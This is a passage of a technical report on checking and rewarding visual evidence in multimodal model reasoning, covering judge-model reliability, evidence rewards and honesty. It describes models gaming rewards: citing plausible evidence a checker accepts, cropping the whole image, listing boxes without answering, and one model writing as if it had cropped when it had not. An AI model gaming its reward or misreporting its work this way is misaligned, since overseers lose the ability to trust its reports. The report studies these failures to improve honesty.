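The corrected rate is less precise than the human labels it relies on. Most of the uncertainty comes from c, because a small error in the share of true claims passed affects 920 claims out of 1,000. The last row uses PPI++, a method that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with the formula. It starts from the rate in the labelled claims and adjusts it:

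estimate = rate in labelled claims + λ (m in all claims − m in labelled claims),

where λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a checker like this one, the main benefit is finding individual false claims, since it adds little to the estimate of the rate.

The formula can also give a wrong result when we measure the checker's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Suppose 8% of each model's claims are false, but the second model describes finer details, and the checker passes only 85% of its true claims. The second model's measured rate of false claims is 21%. Correcting it with the error rates from the first model gives about 14%, so the second model seems to fabricate far more than the first.

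Fiedler found that a judge's error rates on text-only biology questions depended on which model wrote the answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, s + c − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher, with an interval that excluded a tie.

### One judge compared with people

Uppaal and colleagues tested their judges on 300 reasoning chains that two of the paper's authors also labelled. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 0.93 for identifying perception steps but only 0.69 for identifying unfaithful ones. Its score for unfaithful steps ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 across the three sources of questions. Judges are evidently better at recognising a claim about the image than at deciding whether it's true.

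These correlations compare the number of steps of each kind in a chain. If the annotators reject the sentence about the two customers and the judge rejects the one about the neon sign, their counts match exactly because each found one unfaithful step. We therefore can't calculate s or c from the correlation of 0.69, and agreement on individual sentences could be lower.

The researchers also compared methods for detecting unfaithful steps as a model writes them. The first three in the table read the model's internal activations:

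| Detector | F1, faithful steps | F1, unfaithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 67.5 | 8.9 |
| HaloScope | 91.5 | 14.9 |
| SAPLMA | 74.9 | 25.4 |
| Prompting | 84.8 | 30.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.6 | 97.8 |

HaloScope's results show that a good score on the most common class can be misleading. It does well on faithful steps, which are the great majority, but is nearly useless for finding unfaithful ones.

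Claude 3.7 scored 97.8 against reference labels from Claude 4 Sonnet, a related model. The two models' correlations with people on unfaithful steps were only 0.66 and 0.69. The measures differ, so we can't subtract one from the other. But if the two models make many of the same mistakes, we would expect them to agree almost perfectly with each other and only moderately with people.

This also affects the rewriting experiment, where Claude 3.7 chose the sentences to rewrite and Claude 4 measured the result. The improvement probably isn't just an artefact, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B did almost as well in Claude 3.7's place. But the low final rate only shows that Claude 4 wrongly flagged very few true sentences. Both Claude models could still have accepted many false ones.

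### Mistakes that judge and model share

A model may mistake a poster for a neon OPEN sign because shops often have one. A judge model trained on similar photos and text may accept the claim for the same reason.

Some results in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about images, getting 96 wrong, and 14 models judged the answers. GPT-5.4 mini rejected only 18% of its own wrong answers, the lowest share of any judge. Two other OpenAI models rejected 28% and 35%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 62%. Shared errors may not be the whole reason, because GPT-5.4 mini also accepted 93% of the right answers and may simply be lenient.

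Judges can also favour their own responses. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had models score their own responses and those of two other models, and found that the judges tended to score their own higher.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 text-only questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The panel's number of effectively independent votes is

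k / (1 + (k − 1) r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2,

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. The panel as a whole was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member on 71.8%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result: ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. A judge from another family is therefore a better second opinion, but it's still far from independent. Both studies used text, so the correlations may differ for images.

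Errors that the checker shares with the model can also make the correction formula inaccurate. Suppose a checker flags 90% of the errors that researchers plant but only half of the model's own, more plausible ones. If 80 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 40 of those and wrongly flags 92 true claims, for a measured error rate of 13.2%. If s, the share of false claims the checker catches, is set to 0.9 based on the planted errors, the formula gives a corrected rate of 4%, half the true rate of 8%.

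### Whether judges use the image

A judge model can score well on a benchmark without relying much on the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked judge models which of two answers people had preferred. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one of two benchmarks, and no judge lost more than five points on either.

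This seems to be because the better answer was usually also the more informative one, which a judge can recognise from the text. When the more informative answer was the wrong one, accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower. In one example, which asked for the name of a park, the judge preferred an answer that invented a name and claimed it was on a bench. When the same model was asked the question directly, it correctly replied that the image didn't show the name.

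*MM-JudgeBias* tests this by having judges score a response from 1 to 10, then score it again with a black image or an unrelated one. The table shows how much of the possible drop in score occurred. A fall from 9 to 1 counts as 100%, and a fall from 9 to 7 as 25%:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 96% |
| o3 | 28% | 34% |
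| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8% | 21% |

Some of these judges give a description nearly the same score even when they never received the picture it describes. The low scores don't seem to result from forcing the judge to give a number. When the researchers allowed "N/A" as a verdict, GPT-5 mini used it for only 17% of samples, and the overall results changed little.

Planting errors tests a judge more directly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, changed one visual detail in an accurate reasoning trace and counted how often a judge scored the accurate version higher. A judge that ignores the image would succeed at most half the time, since ties count as failures. The average success rates over four datasets were 48% for Llama-3.2-Vision, 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 65% for GPT-4o, 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% for VisualPRM-8B,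 a small model trained specifically to score reasoning steps.

Khanbayov and Kurban also edited the images to make the planted errors true, then tested whether the verdicts changed. This test can make a judge look worse than it is, because the judge may miss the edit. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision preferred the accurate trace every time, yet none of its verdicts changed after the edits. Someone who ran only the edited-image test would have concluded that the model ignored the images.

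Tests with blank images have a different weakness, because a judge can react to a missing image without comparing the claims with what the image shows. Four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when an unrelated image replaced it.

A judge can also miss an error it can recognise. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared accurate responses with versions containing a false visual detail. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to score the accurate version higher in 30.5% of pairs, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B in 23.5%. In more than half of these failures, the judge answered correctly when asked directly about the image. Training on such pairs cut Flex-Judge's failure rate to 14.3%.

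### Explanations and boxes can mislead a judge

In Cai and colleagues' main experiment, the judges received the same answers with and without an explanation. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, and 29.7% when there was a plain, plausible one. Because they also rejected fewer right answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%), overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hides most of the loss in error detection.

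Marking a region made judges miss more errors. On a separate set of questions about photos, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with one, and 50.3% when a red box also marked the object named in the answer. The boxes marked those objects accurately, but the objects were the wrong answers to the questions. A box around a real poster could similarly make "a neon OPEN sign" more convincing.

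This is a good reason to give the judge one claim at a time, without the rest of the justification. Asking it what the region shows before revealing the claim may also help, but the evidence for such remedies is mixed. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when told to be conservative or to answer the question themselves first. Telling them to be conservative added 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B, but InternVL3.5-8B did slightly worse with that instruction.

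### When people disagree

Human labels contain errors as well, and these also matter more when false claims are rare. Suppose a checker is perfect, but the people who label the 1,000 claims mislabel 3% of the true ones and 3% of the false ones. They will label about 105 claims as false, but only 78 of those are actually false. The checker flags those 78 and not the other 27, so it appears to miss about a quarter of the false claims.

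Annotators disagree much more about regions. Two people's boxes typically have an IoU of only about 0.5, both in PadChest-GR and in the document benchmark that Ma and colleagues cite. A model's box score should therefore be reported alongside the score that one annotator's boxes get against another's. If the model scores about as well as a second annotator, any further gain may only mean that it imitates the first annotator more closely.

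How people do the labelling matters too. Lai and Huang had one of the paper's authors audit their judge's verdicts, and the author accepted at least 99% of them for every model. But the author could see the judge's verdict, which makes agreement more likely. Lai and Huang also acknowledge that they can't rule out bias from using GPT-4o-mini to judge GPT-5.1.

In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), several models mark the false words in a reply, and a majority vote decides whether each character is marked. Human annotators tended to disagree where the models disagreed, so those claims are good candidates for human review. People should also review some claims on which all the models agree, because models can be unanimously wrong, as in Kohli.

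### Validating a checker

1. **Label a human sample.** Choose a few hundred claims at random from the model under test. Have two people label each one with the image but without the checker's verdict, and have a third person settle disagreements. Keep a separate count of claims that remain disputed.
2. **Plant errors.** Take claims that people marked as true and change one visual detail in each to something plausible, such as "poster" to "neon sign". Record how many the checker flags, and compare this with its results on the model's own false claims.
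3. **Run the judge without the image.** Repeat the test with no image and with an unrelated image of the same kind. If the judge separates true claims from false ones almost as well without the right image, it's mostly relying on the text.
4. **Add a judge from another model family.** Send the claims on which the two judges disagree to people, along with a random sample of those on which they agree.
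5. **Report both error rates.** Give the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims passed, each with an interval, alongside the raw and corrected rates of fabricated evidence. Repeat the human sample for every model in a comparison, and again after any training that changes how a model writes its claims.

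## Rewarding models for evidence that passes a check

Developers can also use a check for fabricated evidence to help train later models. In reinforcement learning, they can add the check's score to the reward so that the model learns to cite evidence that passes.

Most of the systems below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, a program gives each reply a reward R, and the update makes a reply more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

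A = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Suppose a model answers the question about the shop four times and says "open" each time. Two replies cite the lights and two cite the neon sign. If only the answer counts, all four replies get a reward of 1, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. If real evidence adds 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The replies that cite the lights then have an advantage of +1, and those that cite the sign have −1. The check therefore provides a training signal even on questions the model always answers correctly.

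A model that never cites a region can't earn a reward for citing the right one. Training therefore usually starts by having the model imitate written examples that include boxes or crops in their reasoning.

### Does the box match an annotated one?

The most direct reward compares the model's boxes with boxes that annotators have drawn. Wang and colleagues trained TreeVGR, the model they tested on TreeBench, in this way. Its reward is the sum of an answer score, a format score and a box score, each between 0 and 1. The box score is

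R_IoU = ½ (recall + precision).

The program computes recall by finding each annotated box's highest IoU with any cited box and averaging these values. It computes precision the same way, but finds each cited box's highest IoU with any annotated box.

Suppose the annotated evidence in the shop photo is the lamp and the customer:

| Boxes the model cites | Recall | Precision | Box score |
|---|---|---|---|
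| The lamp and the customer, exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The lamp only, exactly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Five copies of the lamp's box | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The lamp, the customer and eight patches of bare wall | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last row would score as well as the first if the score used recall alone. A model scored only on precision could cite one box it is likely to get right and leave out the rest of the evidence. The third row shows that the combined score doesn't penalise duplicates.

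The researchers trained versions with different parts of the reward. The table gives the share of right answers on three benchmarks, along with the average IoU on TreeBench:

| Training | TreeBench | IoU on TreeBench | V\* Bench | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 37.0% | – | 71.2% | 42.3% |
| Imitation only | 39.0% | 0.23 | 76.4% | 48.4% |
| Then rewards for answer and format | 38.0% | 0.27 | 87.9% | 51.6% |
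| The same, plus recall | 0% | 0.78 | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus precision | 45.4% | 0.21 | 89.5% | 52.6% |
| The same, plus both | 50.4% | 0.44 | 91.1% | 54.9% |

The version rewarded for recall but not precision kept listing boxes and never reached an answer. Its high IoU shows that the benchmark's IoU measure doesn't penalize extra boxes.

Comparing the last row with the third isolates the effect of the box score. The gain is 12.4 points on TreeBench but only about 3 on each of the other benchmarks. Most of TreeVGR's improvement on V\* Bench came without any box score, and the researchers attribute it mainly to training questions from the V\* dataset.

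Better boxes also can't fully explain the better answers. The precision-only version had a lower IoU than the version with no box score, but its accuracy on TreeBench was 7.4 percentage points higher.

TreeVGR needed about 37,000 training questions with annotated boxes. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, produced such annotations automatically:

1. A large model answers questions about photos, and the researchers keep the reasoning that led to right answers.
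2. A language model lists the objects that the reasoning depends on.
3. An agent built around SAM 3, a model that outlines objects, finds the pixels of each one. Objects it can't find drop off the list.
4. A program converts each outline to a box or a point.
5. A language model marks where the reasoning mentions each object, and a program fills in the coordinates.

This gave them 19,909 examples, which they used to train two kinds of model from Gemma3-4B, one that cites boxes as it reasons and one that cites points. During reinforcement learning, a small judge model matches the objects in a reply with those on the list. Each listed object then gets an IoU score for boxes or an F1 score for points that land on the right objects, and it scores zero if the reply doesn't mention it.

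The table compares accuracy without and with this reward:

| Benchmark | Boxes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 37.2% → 38.8% | 39.0% → 39.3% |
| CountQA (counting) | 10.7% → 11.2% | 12.3% → 11.7% |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 66.8% → 68.1% | 65.4% → 64.7% |
| EmbSpatial (spatial relations) | 57.6% → 59.9% | 60.3% → 60.9% |
| SpatialMQA (spatial relations) | 37.6% → 38.7% | 39.1% → 39.0% |
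| MultihopSpatial (spatial relations) | 34.9% → 37.7% | 37.0% → 37.0% |

Rewarding boxes improved scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.6 points on average, while rewarding point coordinates made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the point reward is too coarse to learn from. As a misplaced box moves onto the shop's lamp, its IoU rises gradually, so each small improvement earns more reward. A point earns the same reward anywhere on the lamp and none just outside it.

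The model that cites points may also have had less to gain from the reward. It already did better than the model that cites boxes on five of the six benchmarks when neither was rewarded. Even with the reward, the box model beat the unrewarded point model on only two.

The paper also reports that both kinds of model far outperform one trained to reason without citing regions. That comparison means little, because the third model's training went wrong. Its replies kept getting shorter, and it ended up worse than the original Gemma on all six benchmarks.

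This reward does not penalise citations that match nothing on the list of objects, because the list is incomplete. It only caps the number of citations. If a model boxes the lamp correctly and then adds a box for an invented "neon OPEN sign", the extra box does not lower its reward. TreeVGR's precision term would penalise that box, but it would also penalise a box around real evidence that the annotators had left out. TreeVGR's score also does not depend on labels, so a box on an annotated poster would get full credit even if the model called it a neon sign.

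### Does the crop show something relevant?

A judge model can check a crop without any annotated boxes. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a model that writes short programs to crop and enlarge images, first used a judge to measure existing models on V\* Bench. GPT-4o received the question and one crop at a time, and judged whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentions. Of the questions DeepEyes answered correctly, only 57% had a crop that passed. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figure was 43%.

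Even these figures come from a lenient check. A reply passes if at least one of its crops shows at least one of the objects in question. If the question is whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman, a crop of the woman alone is enough.

Hou and colleagues blame rewards that depend on the final answer, or on whether the model used a tool, but not on what the tool returned. Their own reward for a reply is

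R = λ_acc × answer score + λ_tool × average crop score,

with a smaller weight on the crops than on the answer. During training, a different judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each crop. It receives the question and the crop, but never the model's reasoning or code. That keeps a persuasive explanation from swaying the judge, as explanations did in the experiments of Cai and colleagues.

On questions that don't require searching the image, crops earn no reward, so the model can't gain by making pointless ones. Only clear misuse, such as invalid coordinates, changes the score. On search questions, the model may still be rewarded for pointless crops, because the judge's instructions award 1 for a clear match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match at all.

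The next table shows the results as shares of all questions, including those the model got wrong. HR-Bench 8K has much larger photos than V\* Bench:

| Model | V\* Bench, right answers | Right, with the target in a crop | HR-Bench 8K, right answers | Right, with the target in a crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
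| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% | 71.2% | 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

On V\* Bench, 80% of CodeV's right answers (68.0 / 84.8) came with a crop of the target. DeepEyes had just as many right answers but far fewer such crops. On HR-Bench 8K, CodeV's share was only 19%, but that was about twice DeepEyes' share.

Thyme's low figures have a different cause. It cropped the image in fewer than 10% of its replies, and often wrote as if it had a cropped image when it had never made one. Checking the log of its tool calls is enough to catch this.

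The judges in training and testing had nearly the same task, so some improvement on this measure was likely. A more independent test replaced every crop with a random one from elsewhere in the photo. CodeV's written reasoning then changed on 83% of questions, compared with 28% for Pixel-Reasoner and 5% for DeepEyes. CodeV's final answer changed on only 9%, because it often answered without the crop instead.

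CodeV's reward doesn't depend on how the model describes a crop, so a model trained with it can learn to make the right crop and still misreport what the crop shows. This may help explain why, in Zhao and colleagues' wrong-crop test, CodeV acknowledged the target in only 12% of the crops that contained it.

Adding the crop score to the reward for correct answers also raised accuracy a little, from an average of 67.5% to 69.7% on the perception benchmarks and from 51.2% to 54.2% on reasoning benchmarks. The model rewarded only for answers gradually stopped using tools, so rewarding correct answers isn't enough to keep a model citing evidence that others can check.

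*SER*, short for Semantic Evidence Reward, extends the idea to video. While reasoning, the model writes claims that each consist of an object, a box and a time. A judge model receives the nearest frame with the box drawn on it, and the crop inside the box. It grades how well the crop supports the correct answer (r) and how well the box fits the object (l), both from 0 to 1. The score for a claim is

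ω × r × l, with ω = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the time between the claim and the nearest frame, and σ is 2 seconds.

Suppose a model cites a customer at the shop door at 12:07, and the nearest frame is from 12:08. Then ω = exp(−1/8) = 0.88. If the crop fully supports the answer (r = 1) but the box is loose (l = 0.5), the claim scores 0.88 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.44. Because the grades are multiplied, a tight box around something irrelevant scores close to zero, and so does a huge box that includes the customer.

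The time factor is weaker than it looks because it measures the distance from the claimed time to the nearest frame the model received, not to the moment when the customer came in. If the model received a frame for 12:30, a claim about 12:30 gets no time penalty, and the judge has to detect that the frame shows no customer. The program also scores only the first three claims in a reply, so it doesn't penalize an invented claim that comes fourth or later.

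SER's judge receives more than CodeV's does, including the correct answer and the model's whole reply. Having the answer makes it easier for the judge to recognise evidence for it. But if the judge is told that the shop is open and the reply mentions a neon sign, it may be more likely to accept a blurry poster as a neon sign. On 750 examples, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the average ratings of three people. The correlation between the people's ratings and IoU was only 0.17, so overlap with a reference box was a poor guide to what they accepted as evidence.

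Most of the improvement in SER's answers came from training with rewards for answers and format alone. On V-STaR, a benchmark that tests what, when and where, this training raised accuracy on the "what" questions from 33.5% to 60.0%, and adding the evidence score raised it to 61.6%. The evidence score had a much larger effect on the boxes, increasing their average overlap from 12.4% to 30.7% when the questions asked for the time before the place, though only from 2.8% to 5.1% when they asked for the place first. The balance between the rewards also matters. In another comparison, doubling the weight on evidence cut the overlap from 18.5% to 0.5%.

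### Is the crop enough to answer from, and no larger than needed?

A crop can show something relevant but leave out what the answer depends on. It can also be so large that it hardly narrows down where the evidence is. In one failure shown in the CodeV paper, the question is where a person stands in relation to a recycling bin, and the model's final crop covers 73% of the photo.

Liu and colleagues designed a reward to prevent both problems. They trained a model of their own with

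R = answer score + format score + α × s × m.

Here s is 1 if the crops are enough for a judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to answer correctly, and 0 if they aren't. The size term m compares the reply's crops with those in other replies to the same question:

m = average number of image tokens in the group / number of image tokens in this reply.

The model receives an image as units called image tokens, so a larger crop uses more of them. The researchers set α to 0.5 and capped m at 2.

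Take a group of two replies, one with a crop of 100 image tokens and the other with a crop of 300. The average is 200, so m is 200 / 100 = 2 for the small crop and 200 / 300 = 0.67 for the large one. If both are sufficient, the bonuses are

0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 and 0.5 × 1 × 0.67 = 0.33.

If the small crop cuts off part of the evidence, s is 0 and the crop gets no bonus, while the large crop still gets 0.33. Tightening a crop therefore increases the model's bonus only if the judge can still answer from it.

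If a right answer earns 1, the bonus can be large enough that a wrong answer with a small, sufficient crop earns as much as a right answer with a useless one.

The researchers compared their model with Pixel-Reasoner, whose training method they had built on. Both GPT-4o and people judged the crops on V\* Bench:

| | Pixel-Reasoner | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, according to GPT-4o | 26% | 61% |
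| Relevance, according to people | 37% | 70% |
| Sufficiency, according to GPT-4o | 41% | 76% |
| Sufficiency, according to people | 44% | 72% |

The human ratings are the strongest evidence here, because they show that the model didn't merely learn to satisfy the judge that trained it. A second version, trained on different questions, scored almost the same with GPT-4o.

The gains were uneven. Relevance reached 83% for questions about a single object's attributes but only 29% for questions about spatial relations. On the HR-Bench 4K questions that involve several objects, neither relevance nor sufficiency improved. One possible reason is that the size term discourages crops wide enough to include two distant objects.

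To find out which parts of the reward matter, the researchers trained four models from the same starting point. The area column adds up all the crops in a reply as a share of the photo:

| Reward | Relevance | Sufficiency | Total crop area | Crops per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 20% | 29% | 15% | 1.4 |
| The same, plus a bonus for making crops | 4% | 8% | 8% | 1.0 |
| The same, plus sufficiency without the size term | 26% | 58% | 199% | 2.0 |
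| The same, plus sufficiency and the size term | 61% | 76% | 4% | 1.0 |

In the second row, the model earned a bonus for including crops, whatever they showed. Such a bonus gives the model no reason to make good crops, and its crops became much worse than those of the model in the first row, which had no crop bonus. This doesn't always happen. Pixel-Reasoner was trained with the same kind of bonus, and its crops were sufficient 41% of the time.

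The model in the third row made its crops sufficient by "cropping" the entire photo, usually twice. GPT-4o could still answer only 58% of the questions from these crops, fewer than from the small crops in the last row. The targets on V\* Bench are tiny, and a crop of the whole photo adds no detail.

Better crops didn't reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy on V\* Bench was 91.1%, up from Pixel-Reasoner's 85.9%, but the gain was less than 1.5 points on each version of HR-Bench. The researchers found no consistent relationship between crop quality and accuracy across models and question types.

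They also repeated their intervention tests on the new model. Wrong crops lowered its accuracy on V\* Bench by 3.7 points, or 7 of 191 questions, compared with 1.6 points for Pixel-Reasoner. The p-value of 0.0156 is consistent with all seven answers changing from right to wrong. The crops therefore seem to affect the new model's answers somewhat more than they affected Pixel-Reasoner's. A mistake in the written reasoning still had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner.

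### Does looking closer improve the justification?

All these rewards apply to regions, so the text the model writes about them can still be wrong, and that text is what most people read. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied this problem in models that decide whether a post with an image and a caption is harmful and that explain their decisions. A moderator who acts on such an explanation needs it to be true of the image.

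The researchers had a checker compare each explanation with the image, fact by fact. They tested seven methods on each of two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, using four datasets, and compared each result with the same model using only step-by-step reasoning. Some methods add extra stages of written analysis, and others let the model zoom in on the image.

Accuracy rose in 47 of the 56 comparisons, but the share of true facts rose in only 7. On one dataset, the DeepEyes method raised the larger model's accuracy from 69.3% to 82.8%, while the share of true facts fell from 80.6% to 74.1%. The models that could zoom in rarely did so, and their crops were often too coarse to help. Most of their false claims were about attributes and relations rather than which objects were present.

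Some explanations with no false visual facts still attributed harm to harmless posts or named the wrong target of a harmful one. In this report's terms, the evidence was present but didn't support the conclusion.

The proposed method compares explanations written with and without visual tools, and rewards the model for using a tool only if the explanation written with it is better grounded in the image. Suppose a model gets three of its four claims about the shop right without zooming in. Zooming in earns a reward if the model then gets all four right, but not if it still gets only three, however well the crop shows the window.

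This resembles Peng and colleagues' test of whether a crop helped, but it measures the truth of the explanation instead of the probability of the right answer. It also removes the incentive to zoom in only for appearance. The researchers report that the method improved visual grounding by about 20% over strong baselines, with comparable accuracy and shorter explanations.

If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a model could raise its score without removing false claims by adding safe, obvious facts. With one false claim, an explanation with four claims is 75% true, and one with ten is 90% true. The explanations here were shorter, which suggests that this didn't happen, but developers who use such a reward should also track the number of false claims per explanation.

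### A gate instead of a bonus

In most of these systems, good evidence adds to the reward for a right answer. A check can also act as a gate, so that a right answer earns nothing unless its evidence passes. With a bonus of 0.5, the two designs compare like this:

| Reply | Bonus | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, real evidence | 1.5 | 1 |
| Right answer, fabricated evidence | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, real evidence | 0.5 | 0 |
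| Wrong answer, fabricated evidence | 0 | 0 |

The answer "open, because of the neon sign" still gets two thirds of the full reward with the bonus, but no more than a wrong answer with the gate. The gate therefore removes the incentive to guess and then invent a reason.

However, the gate makes the checker's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a checker passes 90% of true claims, and a reply has a right answer and three true claims. If the checker's errors are independent, all three claims pass only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. The other 27% of replies get no reward, whereas with a bonus they would lose only the extra 0.5. A gate can also stall training at the start, because if no reply in a group passes, they all get zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

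*PEARL*, a training method from November 2025, tests the model on a checklist of simple questions about what the image shows, instead of checking the claims in its reply. If the model fails, PEARL holds back training on its longer reasoning. For the shop, the questions might be how many customers there are and what hangs in the window. A model that passes can evidently make out the poster, but it could still call the poster a neon sign in its justification, and the checklist wouldn't catch that.

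## Whether such rewards make models more honest

A model can see something in a photo and still not report it truthfully. Developers who reward models for citing evidence hope to make their reports more truthful, but the model could learn either to report what the photo shows or just to write things that pass the check.

### What honesty would require

A person who misreads a distant sign and reports what they thought they read is wrong but honest. Accuracy and honesty are distinct in models too. We can ask for honest behaviour from a model without settling whether it has beliefs or intentions.

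An honest model would cite only what it has grounds to think is in the input. A model that mistakes a blurry poster for a neon OPEN sign has some grounds for its claim, but one that reports the sign because shops often have one has no grounds, even if the photo happens to contain one. We can tell these cases apart by changing what the photo shows in the shop window and checking whether the claim changes.

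An honest model also wouldn't cite evidence it found after choosing its answer as the reason for that answer. If the question alone led the model to "open" and it noticed the lights later, it could honestly say "the lights are also on", but not "open, because the lights are on".

An honest model would say when it can't see what the question asks about. If a photo is too dark to show the window, for example, the model would reply that the window isn't visible.

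### Two hypotheses

A model's evidence scores may rise after training with an evidence reward because the model now reports what it finds in the image more faithfully (the *honest citation* hypothesis). They may also rise because it has learned what kind of evidence the checker tends to accept (the *plausible citation* hypothesis).

Both kinds of model cite a lit lamp when the lamp is lit and the checker can recognise it, but they behave differently where the checker makes mistakes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward reduces a complicated goal to one number, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can get the same score.

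A small calculation shows how a checker's mistakes can favour plausible citation. Let p be the probability that the window has a neon sign, given what the model can make out. As before, c is the share of true claims the checker passes and s the share of false claims it flags. A claim about the sign then passes with probability

p c + (1 − p)(1 − s).

Suppose a claim earns +1 if it passes and −1 if the checker flags it, while leaving the sign out earns 0. Citing the sign then raises the expected reward if the claim passes more than half the time. With a perfect checker, this requires p > 0.5, meaning the sign is more likely present than absent. If the checker passes 90% of true claims (c = 0.9) and flags 60% of false ones (s = 0.6), the requirement is 0.4 + 0.5p > 0.5, or p > 0.2, so the model can gain by citing a sign that is probably absent. If flagged claims earn 0 instead of −1, citing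 the sign raises the expected reward whenever the claim has any chance of passing.

The hypotheses make different predictions about behaviour outside the rewarded cases:

| Test after training | Honest citation predicts | Plausible citation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Score the evidence with a checker that had no part in training | Scores rise here too | Scores rise mainly with the training checker |
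| Check claims that earned no reward | They become more accurate | They stay the same or get worse |
| Remove the evidence | The model reports that it's missing | The model still cites something |
| Alter the evidence | The citation changes, and the answer too if it depended on the evidence | The citation, the answer or both stay the same |

No single row is enough to show whether these rewards make models more honest. A new checker may miss the same errors as the old one. A model may also get better at cropping without becoming more honest about what the crops show. And the same model could cite evidence honestly on simple questions about colour but cite evidence that is merely plausible on hard questions about position.

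### A reward for mentioning the right things

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether adding evidence to a reward helps. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on questions about images that a model should answer if harmless and refuse if risky.

They compared rewards that take progressively more into account:

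- The outcome reward depends mainly on whether the model refused and whether the question was risky.
- The answer-aware reward also gives credit for words that appear in a reference answer.
- The evidence reward adds credit for mentioning things on a list of what the image shows. The list comes from another model and has 19 entries on average.

The bonus for evidence is

1.5 × √(share of the listed items that the reply mentions),

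and a penalty of 2 × the share of the reply's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer works against it. The total reward counts the bonus at half weight and the penalty at 0.8.

If the list for the shop photo has 16 items and a reply mentions four of them, the bonus is 1.5 × √(4/16) = 0.75. A reply that recites the whole list gets 1.5. The check also ignores how the words relate to each other. If the photo shows a red door and a blue poster, "a blue door and a red poster" gets the same score as the correct description.

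To measure reward hacking, a judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, labelled each reply to 320 test questions. The table gives the share it labelled as hacking:

| Model size | Outcome reward | Answer-aware reward | With keyword evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

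Results were worse at all four model sizes with the keyword evidence reward. The differences were small, about 7 to 11 replies out of 320, and any one of them could easily be chance. If the evidence term had no effect, the rate would still rise at all four sizes about one time in 16. A larger gap appeared when the researchers added ambiguous questions to both training and testing. The smallest model's rate was then 30.6% with the answer-aware reward and 36.7% with keyword evidence, a difference of about 31 replies out of 512.

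The researchers checked replies to chart questions differently, by having Qwen3-VL-235B grade them during training. Given the image, the question and the reply, it graded the reply as grounded in the image (+2), partly grounded (+0.5) or not grounded (−2). Adding this grade to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check decides whether an evidence reward helps. They describe the comparison as holding the intervention fixed and varying only the checker. But the task varied as well:

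| | Questions to answer or refuse | Questions about charts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 25.5% → 27.7% | No result |
| Judge model | No result | 10.0% → 8.5% |

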